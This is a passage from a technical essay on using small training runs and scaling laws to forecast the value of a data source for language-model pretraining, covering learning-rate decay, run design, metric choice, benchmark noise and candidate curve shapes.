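This explanation was mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected one suspected fault at a time. They measured the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C. Kaplan and colleagues had found a = 0.88, and Hoffmann and colleagues about 0.5.

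| Training setup (RefinedWeb data) | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Compute of the model's last layer counted | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup, the initial rise of the learning rate | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decayed by the end of every run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The best runs in the reproduction used less than 10 billion tokens of a 131-billion-token schedule, so their learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Their losses were too high, but because the decay was almost equally incomplete in all of them, this barely affected which model size came out best.

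A data buyer needs to forecast the loss itself, and checkpoints taken before the learning rate has fully decayed distort that forecast. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets. Suppose the five shorter results in the series of doublings come from checkpoints with losses 0.03 too high, while the result at 32 billion tokens comes from the finished run. The forecast for 256 billion tokens will then be about 0.028 too low, because the drop in loss from the decay is fitted as if it came from more data. If all six losses were 0.03 too high, the forecast would also be 0.03 too high, but the predicted improvement would be right. The checkpoints of a cosine run are closer to the first case, since most of the decay comes late.

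The two findings are compatible because they concern different degrees of precision. Choshen and colleagues treat a 4% error as about the best a scaling law can achieve, partly because every widely adopted training change they found had improved the loss by at least that much. At a loss of 2.0, a 4% error is 0.08, which is most of the drop from 32 to 256 billion tokens in the example. With that tolerance, an excess of 0.03 in some checkpoints hardly matters, and the additional points make the fit less sensitive to one unusual model. But an excess of 0.03 is too large for a developer trying to measure a gain of 0.02 to 0.04.

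Comparing the source run and its baseline at the same checkpoint would cancel part of the excess, since they are equally unfinished. But the decay may help one kind of data more than another. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that comparing training methods before the planned end can favour the wrong one, and the same could be true of data sources.

Branching from one long run produces finished runs of several lengths with less compute than training each from scratch. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) keep the learning rate constant through the long run. At each length of interest, they start a branch from a checkpoint and lower the rate to zero over a short cooldown. With a cooldown of 20% of the steps, a model with 210 million parameters reached almost exactly the same loss as with the best cosine schedule.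 A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.2 on benchmarks with this method and 46.3 with cosine. Averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints also lowers the loss without extra training, but by less than a cooldown does.

For the six doublings, the shared run would need only 25.6 billion tokens and the branches another 12.6 billion, for a total of about 38 billion instead of 63 billion. By the same arithmetic, the 70,000-step annealing series of Ostapenko and colleagues would shrink to about 43,000 steps, although the new schedule might also change the gains. However, the best peak learning rate can depend on the length of the run, as *Survey of Optimizers* points out, so a single shared run can't suit every branch perfectly.

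### What model size to use

A developer who knows which model the data is for does best to test that model, because fixing the model size leaves only the three unknowns of the data curve. If that model is too expensive to test, the developer has to train smaller ones and fit the two-variable law, which has separate terms for model size N and training tokens D. It then matters which combinations of N and D the runs use.

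A common choice is to train every model at the same tokens-per-parameter ratio, such as 20. DataDecide, a suite of models for testing data choices, used a single ratio of 100. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why such runs say little about the value of data. If every run has D = kN, the law becomes

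L = E + A N^(-α) + B k^(-β) N^(-β)

If the two exponents are equal, both terms contain the same power of N and merge into one:

L = E + (A + B k^(-α)) N^(-α) = E + ψ N^(-α)

The runs can determine ψ, but infinitely many pairs of A and B give the same ψ. For example, let α = β = 0.3 and k = 20, so that ψ = A + 0.407B. The three pairs below have the same ψ and predict identical losses for every run at the ratio of 20. However, they predict different drops in loss when a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

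| A | B | ψ | Fall in loss from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | 200 | 563 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 400 | 563 | 0.16 |
| 319 | 600 | 563 | 0.24 |

In practice the exponents differ slightly, which helps only a little. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio between the two terms changes by just 18% when the model becomes 15 times larger. The condition number measures how much better the runs determine one combination of A and B than another. Kricheli and colleagues prove that it grows as 1/(α − β)², which is a factor of 278 for these exponents.

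They tested the effect with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters, trained on five text collections. The first design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5. The second crossed 10 model sizes with 12 data amounts, so the ratio varied much more widely. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and compared the errors on models left out of the fits. The second design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and its typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the first.

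That figure overstates the amount of evidence, because the 1,500 comparisons are 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, each fitted from 30 random starting points. The varied design won on average in 49 of the 50 combinations. The narrow design also had 12 ratios, so the experiment shows that wide coverage beat narrow coverage but doesn't directly measure how bad a single ratio is. The advantage is uncertain at larger scales. When Kricheli and colleagues compared equally large subsets of runs from ten public releases, the varied subsets won only 50% of the time, and 47% on the five releases with fully trained models. None of those subsets used a single ratio, so the result doesn't weaken the argument against training at only one.

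They recommend using two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400, and dividing the runs evenly between them over a range of model sizes. Their example has 20 runs. A developer with six would have only three at each ratio. Fitting five unknowns to six runs leaves almost no data to average out the noise. With so few runs, using one model size is better, as close as possible to the intended one.

### Which learning rate to use

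Most developers who compare data sources train on all of them with the same learning rate, but the rate they choose can change which source does better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* In one test, a model with 125 million parameters did better on the web data set DCLM than on a version with more duplicates removed, but the order reversed at a slightly higher learning rate.

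A single training step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training data, v the gradient of the validation loss, H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. The step changes the validation loss by about

−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term is the improvement from moving in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second is the damage from stepping too far along a curved loss surface. Suppose v·g is 1.0 for source A and 0.9 for source B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 6 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06. The ranking switches at η = 0.05, and below that the source with the larger first term lowers the loss more.

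Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing sources at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. They compared 23 data recipes, including different mixtures of domains, filters and levels of deduplication. They ranked the recipes using small models of 70 million to 125 million parameters, then compared these rankings with those from larger models whose settings they had tuned separately for each recipe. At normal learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. Choosing the recipe that ranked first at a normal rate could raise the larger model's loss by more than 0.25.

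This method corrects the ranking of sources, but its results can't be used as points on a data-scaling curve. Its stated objective is to predict which of two recipes is better, not by how much. A model trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate learns far less from each token, so its gain is a poor estimate of the gain in a normal run. The main experiments also used a single ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and a ranking at one amount of data can't show whether the order changes with more data. The method is most useful for reducing a long list of sources to two or three that justify a full series of runs.

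Those runs need a realistic learning rate, and the best rate changes with scale. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) models the best rate as a power law in model size and amount of data, but estimating that law takes more runs. Poor settings do the most harm in the smallest runs. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss there by up to 0.5 but made little difference in the largest runs. A power law with a floor extrapolated the losses well only in their tuned design.

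In the series of doublings, if only the shortest run's loss is 0.02 too high, the forecast for 256 billion tokens is 0.017 too high. The curve then appears to level off early, so the developer undervalues the data. This problem affects annealing runs less because they start from a trained model. It is still worth repeating one short run and its baseline at half the learning rate to see whether the gain changes.

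### Choosing runs one at a time

A developer can use the results of the first few runs to choose the next one, rather than fixing the whole design in advance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an algorithm called SL² in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. It starts with a list of possible runs and their costs, and a target region where the forecast has to be accurate, usually one of much larger runs.

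After each run, SL² fits the scaling law again from 64 starting points. Several quite different fits may match the results about equally well (near-optimal fits). The algorithm groups them by their forecasts and gives each group k a weight w_k. It then splits the uncertainty in the target region into two parts:

- V_intra is the uncertainty within each group, which comes from small changes in the parameters that the measured runs can't rule out.
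- V_inter is the disagreement between groups. For a single target it equals Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)², where f_k is the forecast of group k and f̄ is the weighted average forecast.

For each possible run x, the algorithm estimates how much the result would reduce both parts, and divides by a power of the cost c:

S(x) = (ΔV_intra + ΔV_inter) / c(x)^0.4

The run with the highest score comes next. Because the score divides by the cost raised to the power 0.4, a run that costs ten times as much needs to reduce the uncertainty only 2.5 times as much to get the same score. Dividing by the full cost would favour cheap runs more strongly.

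Li and colleagues tested this on existing results from eight kinds of scaling experiment, revealing each result only when the algorithm chose that run. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average of the target runs. SL² averaged 0.79 with a budget of 10% of the cost of all the available runs, or 50% for two of the eight kinds. Choosing runs at random gave 0.34. Fitting all the available runs gave 0.71, which is worse than fitting only the runs SL² chose. This can happen when the equation is only approximately right, because runs far from the target pull the fit in the wrong direction.

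Most of the benefit comes from choosing runs with the target in mind. An older method that does this using a single best fit averaged 0.77. Avoiding cheap runs doesn't explain the benefit by itself, because fits to the more expensive half of the runs averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for the cheaper half. In the task closest to a decision about buying data, which predicts loss from model size, total tokens and unique tokens, SL² scored 0.86 with 10% of the budget, while fitting all 161 runs scored 0.79.

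A developer with six runs can't use SL² as published, because it begins with the cheapest 2.5 runs per unknown, which means seven or eight runs for the power law with a floor. But the principle still applies. The three curves with floors of 0, 1.8 and 2.1 fit the example's losses at 1 and 2 billion tokens equally well, but they differ by up to 0.037 at 4 billion tokens and up to 0.166 at 16 billion. The longer run costs four times as much and separates the curves four and a half times as far, with no more noise. It would score higher, because the score depends on squared differences and only partly on cost.

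### A design for six runs

The following plan assumes that the developer is testing one source, trains at the intended model size, and can afford a run with at most 32 billion tokens from that source. A developer with a different limit can scale all the amounts in proportion.

| Order | Source tokens (billion) | Share of total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1% | Start of the curve |
| 2 | 0.5, different seed | 1% | Rough measure of noise |
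| 3 | 2 | 3% | Early slope |
| 4 | 8 | 14% | Bend |
| 5 | 32 | 54% | Point nearest the forecast |
| 6 | 16, or 32 with a different seed | 27% | Chosen after a first fit |

Each run completes its learning-rate decay, and all use the same share of source text. The first four use less than a fifth of the tokens, so the developer can stop before using most of them if the source shows no benefit. After the fifth, the developer fits the curve and examines the fits that are nearly as good as the best one. If the result at 32 billion tokens doesn't follow the trend of the others, it is better to use the sixth run to repeat that size with a second seed. Otherwise, a run at 16 billion tokens adds a new data amount at half the cost.

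With 16 billion as the sixth run, the total is 59 billion source tokens and the forecast error at 256 billion is 2.2σ, or 0.017 for σ = 0.008. This design uses fewer tokens than the six doublings and gives a more accurate forecast. As a check, a fit to the other five runs should predict the loss at 32 billion tokens to within about 0.03, allowing two standard deviations for noise. A larger error suggests that the equation doesn't suit the source or that something went wrong in one of the runs.

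These six runs all include the source, and measuring its gain also requires a baseline run at each of the five lengths. If the six runs must include the baselines, they can cover only three lengths, such as 1, 5.7 and 32 billion tokens. Each gain then includes the noise of two runs, and the forecast error at 256 billion tokens rises to about 4.4σ, or 0.035. For a source whose gain is around 0.04, six runs are enough to show whether it helps at the longest length tested, but not to forecast how much more it would help at eight times that length.

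## Choosing the score to predict

The forecast errors for the six-run design apply to validation loss. A company that wants a better medical model cares more about how well the model answers medical questions, which can improve without a change in loss on general text. But the scores closest to what the company wants tend to be the hardest to extrapolate.

### One question under five scores

The table uses invented numbers for three models, each better than the last, answering the question "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" The four options are vitamins A, C, D and K. The first four rows give the probability each model assigns to each option as the text that follows the question.

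| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C (right) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Vitamin D | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Vitamin A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Vitamin K | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Validation loss (per token) | 2.83 | 2.64 | 2.48 |
| Loss on the correct answer (bits per byte) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

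Validation loss covers the ten tokens of the question as well as the two of the answer, so most of the score depends on predicting how someone words a question, which has little to do with medicine. The example assumes average losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 on the question's tokens.

The loss on the correct answer, or task loss, is −log₂ p for the text of that answer, divided by its length in bytes. In English, a byte is roughly a character. "Vitamin C" is nine bytes long, so the small model's 5.64 bits become 0.63 bits per byte.

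The Brier score and accuracy both compare the four options with each other. For the Brier score, the probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1, so the small model's probabilities become 0.4 for vitamin D and 0.2 for each of the others. Accuracy counts the question as correct only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

For exact match, the model writes its own answer, which counts only if it matches the expected text. If the expected text is "vitamin C" and the large model's most probable reply is "ascorbic acid", the vitamin's chemical name, a strict comparison scores this correct reply 0. Maths benchmarks such as GSM8K reduce this problem by comparing only the final number.

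### Why accuracy can stay at chance

Between the small and the medium model, the probability of the right answer more than triples, but accuracy stays at 0 because vitamin D is still slightly more probable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this dependence on wrong answers as the main reason accuracy is hard to forecast. Predicting accuracy requires knowing how the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one.

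This can keep accuracy on a whole benchmark near 25% for a long time. A model may first learn only that the answer is the name of a vitamin, which makes all four options more probable and leaves their order unchanged. If all four probabilities double, the task loss falls by one bit, or 0.11 bits per byte, while the Brier score and accuracy do not change. The task loss can therefore fall well before the model gets better at choosing between the options, and a fall doesn't guarantee that it will.

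Exact match can stay near zero for even longer when the answer requires many correct steps. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens that must all be right, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 90% per token, it solves 0.003% of the problems. At 95% it solves 0.6%, at 98% about 13%, and at 99% about 37%. The loss per token falls steadily from 0.105 to 0.010 over this range, but a developer looking only at exact match would see almost no improvement until the per-token accuracy reached 98%.

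Experiments support using continuous scores for small models. In tests of batch size with models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that bits per byte generally gave smoother trends than accuracy. Where the bits-per-byte trends had a clear minimum, it occurred at nearly the same batch size as the minimum in validation loss. Ostapenko and colleagues chose the Brier score for a similar reason.

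### Predicting loss first, then accuracy

A developer can forecast accuracy without extrapolating it directly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models in two steps. One model had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

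They first fitted the two-variable law, with its terms for model size and training tokens, to the task loss L of each benchmark. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(-k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b and a + b are the two levels at which the curve flattens, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint, and k sets its steepness. For MMLU the fitted curve was

Acc(L) = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(-4.83(L − 0.62)))

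At high task losses, accuracy flattens at 26%, close to chance. A fall in task loss from 1.25 to 1.20 raises accuracy by only 0.9 points, while the same fall from 0.75 to 0.70 raises it by 4.2 points. Adding more data from a source can therefore improve accuracy by increasing amounts even as it reduces loss by smaller and smaller amounts.

The second step had plenty of data because checkpoints from partway through training lay on nearly the same curve as finished models. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 of these checkpoints.

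The forecasts were within about 2 points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the errors were 10.4 and 11.1 points. Shrinking the ladder of small models to only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

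Any error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted accuracy. At the steepest part of the fitted curves, an error of 0.01 in task loss shifts MMLU accuracy by 0.9 points and HellaSwag accuracy by 2.3. This can be a serious problem for scores that compare the answer options. When Bhagia and colleagues tried one such score, a cross-entropy over the options, the MMLU error grew to 9 and 10 points. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, that score fell only from 0.69 at chance to 0.65 at 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in the predicted score became a large error in the predicted accuracy. The Brier score also compares the options, so it may be better for comparing runs than as a step in predicting accuracy.

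### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit accuracy to training compute C:

−ln Q = A C^(-α)

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The law produces an S-shaped curve with only two unknowns. Suppose a model scores 47.5% on four-option questions, so that Q = 0.3 and −ln Q = 1.20. With α = 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, which gives Q = 0.47 and an accuracy of 60%. A hundred times the compute gives 71%.

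They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, all on 20 tokens per parameter for this test, and fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. They left out scores less than 5 points above chance because these were too noisy. When the law predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

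In a separate comparison on the same kind of data, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average, so they may have had the wrong shape for these models.

Bhagia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy in one step, their average error was above 30 points. This may be because their one-step formula had seven unknowns and they had only 16 finished models to fit it to. The headline errors of the two methods are also not comparable, because Bhagia and colleagues predicted models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run, while the direct test used a factor of only 6.7. At a fixed tokens-per-parameter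 ratio, 6.7 times the compute means only 2.6 times the data.

A fixed ratio also hides the value of extra data for a model of fixed size. For that, Krajewski and colleagues give a version with separate terms:

−ln Q = A N^(-α) + B D^(-β)

The formula's average error was 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit, which had either the most compute or the highest ratio, 160. For a model of fixed size, the formula is again a power law with a floor, so a developer can fit it to −ln Q in the same way as to a loss. The experiments did not test whether the same form describes the gain from one added source.

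### How few tasks scale predictably

Both methods assume that accuracy rises smoothly, but on many tasks it doesn't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling experiment and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as validation loss fell. On the other tasks, accuracy got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

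The 39% figure depends on a strict test, under which a task counted as predictable only if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-shaped curve, the shape Bhagia and colleagues fit, better describes the tasks where accuracy jumped. Some of these tasks would count as successes for the two-step method if the small models had already left the flat part of the curve.

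The results also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of models and improved steadily in another, which was tested with a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed no trend in the second set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

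The choice of validation text may be a bigger problem for someone deciding between data sources. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, the RedPajama models were more accurate at the same loss when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared better, because changing the validation text had changed the models' losses but not their accuracies.

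*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a rule that helps explain this. If models trained on the same data have the same loss, they have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer comparing data sources changes the training data, so models with the same loss may have different capabilities. The rule also fits a result from Bhagia and colleagues, whose models all shared one data mix. When they used the loss on C4 instead of the task loss, the average errors fell to about 2.0 and 3.5 points.

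However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data and found that all the runs lay on one curve relating validation loss to benchmark score. Expanding existing data may change its content less than buying a new medical archive would, though, so a buyer can't count on the same result.

Another possible solution is to use many validation losses. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, predict the score on each of 14 benchmarks by passing a weighted sum of losses through an S-shaped curve. They needed more than 200 validation sets for an accurate fit. Six final scores are too few to estimate that many weights, but checkpoints can supply enough pairs of losses and accuracies.

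### Forecasts for irregular and difficult tasks

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the irregular tasks by replacing fixed equations with a small neural network called NeuNeu. The critics Hu and Cho and their co-author Lourie all worked on it. NeuNeu learned from 144 published training runs how accuracy on 66 tasks tends to change during training. It takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the rest of the run.

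NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws based on average loss, even though the S-shaped laws were given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. About 90% of the improvement came from learning from past accuracies, and the rest came from individual token probabilities. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped laws.

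For a developer with their own ladder, the comparison favours NeuNeu less than it appears to. The S-shaped laws were fitted to one family of models, and their errors were about four times as high on other families as on new runs from that family. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting to models of the same family as the target. NeuNeu also predicts how a run will continue on its current data, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of ten times as much text from a new source.

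When small models score close to zero, there may be no accuracy trend for any of these methods to use. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the questions easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, show it a solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token. They then fit one S-shaped surface over model scale and the amount of help, and use its value at zero help as the forecast.

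On GSM8K, the tested models scored near zero until about 10^22 FLOPs. When given half the words of the solution as a hint, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. A fit that used help from a stronger model and runs of at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted a 10^23-FLOP model's accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same runs was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These tests varied model scale, and the method remains untested on growing amounts of one data source.

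*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also uses worked solutions, but the model only reads them. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top predictions, with more weight given to rare tokens or to points where the model's predictions are uncertain. With models of 4 million to 90 million parameters, these measures ranked 25 training collections for a 1-billion-parameter model as well as direct testing did, using about 10,000 times less compute. Like tests at a very low learning rate, this method can shorten a list of sources but doesn't measure the gain from a purchase.

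### What the question format measures

A benchmark can present the same question in different ways. In the continuation format, the model sees only the question and is scored by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer texts, as in the scurvy example. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options, and the model must predict the letter of the right one. In the generative format, the model writes an answer.

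Ostapenko and colleagues found that whether a source appears to help can depend on the evaluation format. They took Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, added exam-style questions and answers, and trained on the result in short annealing runs. Scores on medical MMLU questions rose substantially in the multiple-choice and generative formats but did not visibly change in the continuation format. The text contained little or no medicine, so the model had most likely learned how to answer exam questions.

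They also did the reverse, removing the exam-style questions from their rephrased medical text. The multiple-choice and generative scores then fell below those of the replay baseline, while the continuation score stayed above it. Since the continuation score improved with the medical text but not with the exam-style questions, the continuation format is unlikely to be simply too insensitive to show an improvement.

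The source of those questions probably strengthened the effect. The model that wrote them had examples from MMLU's validation set in its prompt, so they closely resembled the test in style, though they were not test questions. Text with added instructions had not beaten the baseline in the continuation format, but in the multiple-choice format it did as well as the rephrased text.

A gain from format is still useful if users will ask exam-style questions, but a developer can get it by adding such questions to almost any text, without buying a medical archive. To separate the effect of format from that of medical content, the developer can do a control run on unrelated text with the same kind of questions added, then subtract its score from that of the run on the medical source.

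The continuation format also works better for small models. Bhagia and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose suddenly on all tasks at about the same time. To forecast this accuracy, they needed checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training, which defeats much of the purpose of a low-compute forecast.

### Noise from the size of the test

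Even without other measurement error, a model's accuracy varies slightly from one sample of questions to another. With m questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m). At an accuracy near 50%, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions, 2.2 for the 500 questions of OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, and 0.4 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. It is 1.3 points for the seven medical subjects that Ostapenko and colleagues use, which contain about 1,400 questions.

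These errors are large compared with the gains a buyer hopes to measure. Suppose a source raises accuracy from 49% to 51% on 1,000 questions. If the baseline and the source run were tested on different questions, the standard error of the gain would be √2 × 1.6, or 2.2 points, which is more than the 2-point gain.

Giving both models the same questions reduces this error, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer matter. If only the source run is right on u questions and only the baseline is right on v, then

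gain = (u − v)/m

standard error = √(u + v − (u − v)²/m) / m

With u = 60 and v = 40, the gain is 2 points and the standard error is 1.0. Without pairing, the developer would need about five times as many questions for the same precision. Even with pairing, the gain is only twice its standard error, and differences between seeds add more noise.

Making the problems easier can also help. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints widened the differences between very similar models, so one attempt per problem with a hint ranked them as accurately as five attempts without one.

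A large test can still give an unstable score. Over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, Bhagia and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.95 on OpenBookQA, but 1.9 on BoolQ, which has over 3,000 questions. They report that tasks with a noisier loss also had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten tasks. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Checkpoint noise is a useful warning sign, but low noise doesn't mean a forecast will be accurate.

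For a series of six runs, the task loss on target-domain questions in the continuation format is a sensible score for fitting the curve. The Brier score on the same questions helps show whether the model is improving at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the longer runs are clearly above chance, the developer can also use their checkpoints to fit the S-shaped curve that converts predicted loss into accuracy. If none of the longer runs is clearly above chance, the developer can still forecast the loss but has little basis for converting it into a benchmark score.

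## Choosing the shape of the curve

After choosing a score, a developer has to choose an equation to fit to it. The runs determine the equation's constants, but a handful of runs is often too few to tell which equation is right, and the wrong one can shift the forecast far more than noise does.

### The candidates

The table lists the main shapes for a loss L that falls as the amount of data n grows. All other letters are constants, and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random.

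| Shape | Formula | Behaviour as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = B n^(-β) | Falls towards zero, by the same percentage at each doubling |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + B n^(-β) | Levels off slowly at E |
| Logarithm | L = a − b ln n | Falls by the same amount at each doubling, without limit |
| Shifted power law | L = E + B (n + d)^(-β) | Nearly flat until n approaches d, then like a power law with a floor |
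| Exponential | L = E + B e^(-n/s) | Reaches E within a few multiples of s |
| S-shaped law | (L − E) / (L₀ − L)^a = B n^(-β) | Starts at L₀, falls, and levels off at E |
| Broken power law, one break | L = E + B n^(-c₀) (1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f) | The exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁ around n = d |

Some of these curves are hard to tell apart over a short range. When β ln n is small, n^(-β) is close to 1 − β ln n, so a power law with a small exponent looks like a logarithm.

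Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed the last shape in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowing it from astrophysics. The constant f sets how sharp the break is, and each additional break adds another factor of the same kind. Caballero and colleagues also show that the power laws without a break and the S-shaped law can only move in one direction, so they cannot describe a loss that falls and then rises. A broken power law can, because c₀ + c₁ may be negative.

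Caballero and colleagues tested how well the shapes extrapolate. The broken power law gave the best forecast on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the power law with a floor was best on 4% and 5%. The improvement was sometimes large. For one network on a bird-recognition test, the power law with a floor gave forecasts that were typically off by about 9%, while the broken power law's were off by under 2%.

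That result is little help to a developer with six runs. A broken power law has six unknowns with one break and nine with two, so it could pass through almost any six points. It also can't predict a break beyond the longest run, because the data don't constrain d or c₁. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reviews most of these shapes and considers extrapolations inherently uncertain even with the more flexible ones.

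### Where the shapes part

In the earlier example, the true curve has E = 1.8, B = 0.6 and β = 0.3. The next table compares least-squares fits of four shapes to exact losses from that curve at 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion tokens.

| Shape | Largest miss on the four runs | Forecast at 256 billion | Forecast at 1,024 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.007 | 1.822 | 1.700 |
| Pure power law | 0.006 | 1.839 | 1.735 |
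| Power law with a floor (true) | 0 | 1.914 | 1.875 |
| Exponential | 0.006 | 2.005 | 2.005 |

Every miss is smaller than 0.008, the standard deviation between seeds in the small models discussed earlier, so the runs give no reason to reject any of the four curves. But the loss at 32 billion tokens is 2.012, and the curves' forecasts of how much eight times as much data would lower it range from 0.007 to 0.19.

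Adding two short runs, at 1 and 2 billion tokens, would resolve much of this ambiguity. With all six runs, each of the three wrong shapes misses at least one loss by more than 0.02. This is another reason to spread the runs over a wide range of token counts.

Differences between successive runs offer a quick check of the shape. If the data amounts double each time, a power law with a floor gives

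L(n) − L(2n) = B (1 − 2^(-β)) n^(-β)

If the curve is a power law plus a floor, the floor cancels in the differences between successive doublings of n, and each difference is 2^(-β) times the one before. In the example, the differences are 0.113, 0.091, 0.074, 0.060 and 0.049, each about 81% of the last. With a logarithm, they would all be equal, and with an exponential, they would be nearly zero once n was well past s. With σ = 0.008, each difference has a standard deviation of 0.011, so this check detects only large departures from a power law.

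Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, built a scaling law called Farseer on such differences, using about 1,000 models. At a fixed model size, the differences closely followed a power law. Its exponent and coefficient changed with model size, whereas the law of Hoffmann and colleagues keeps them constant. Letting them vary reduced the average error on runs outside the fitted range from 2.68% to 0.50%. For a data buyer, this supports using a power law with a floor for a single model, but not reusing the exponent from a much smaller model.

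### Why a gain need not follow a power law

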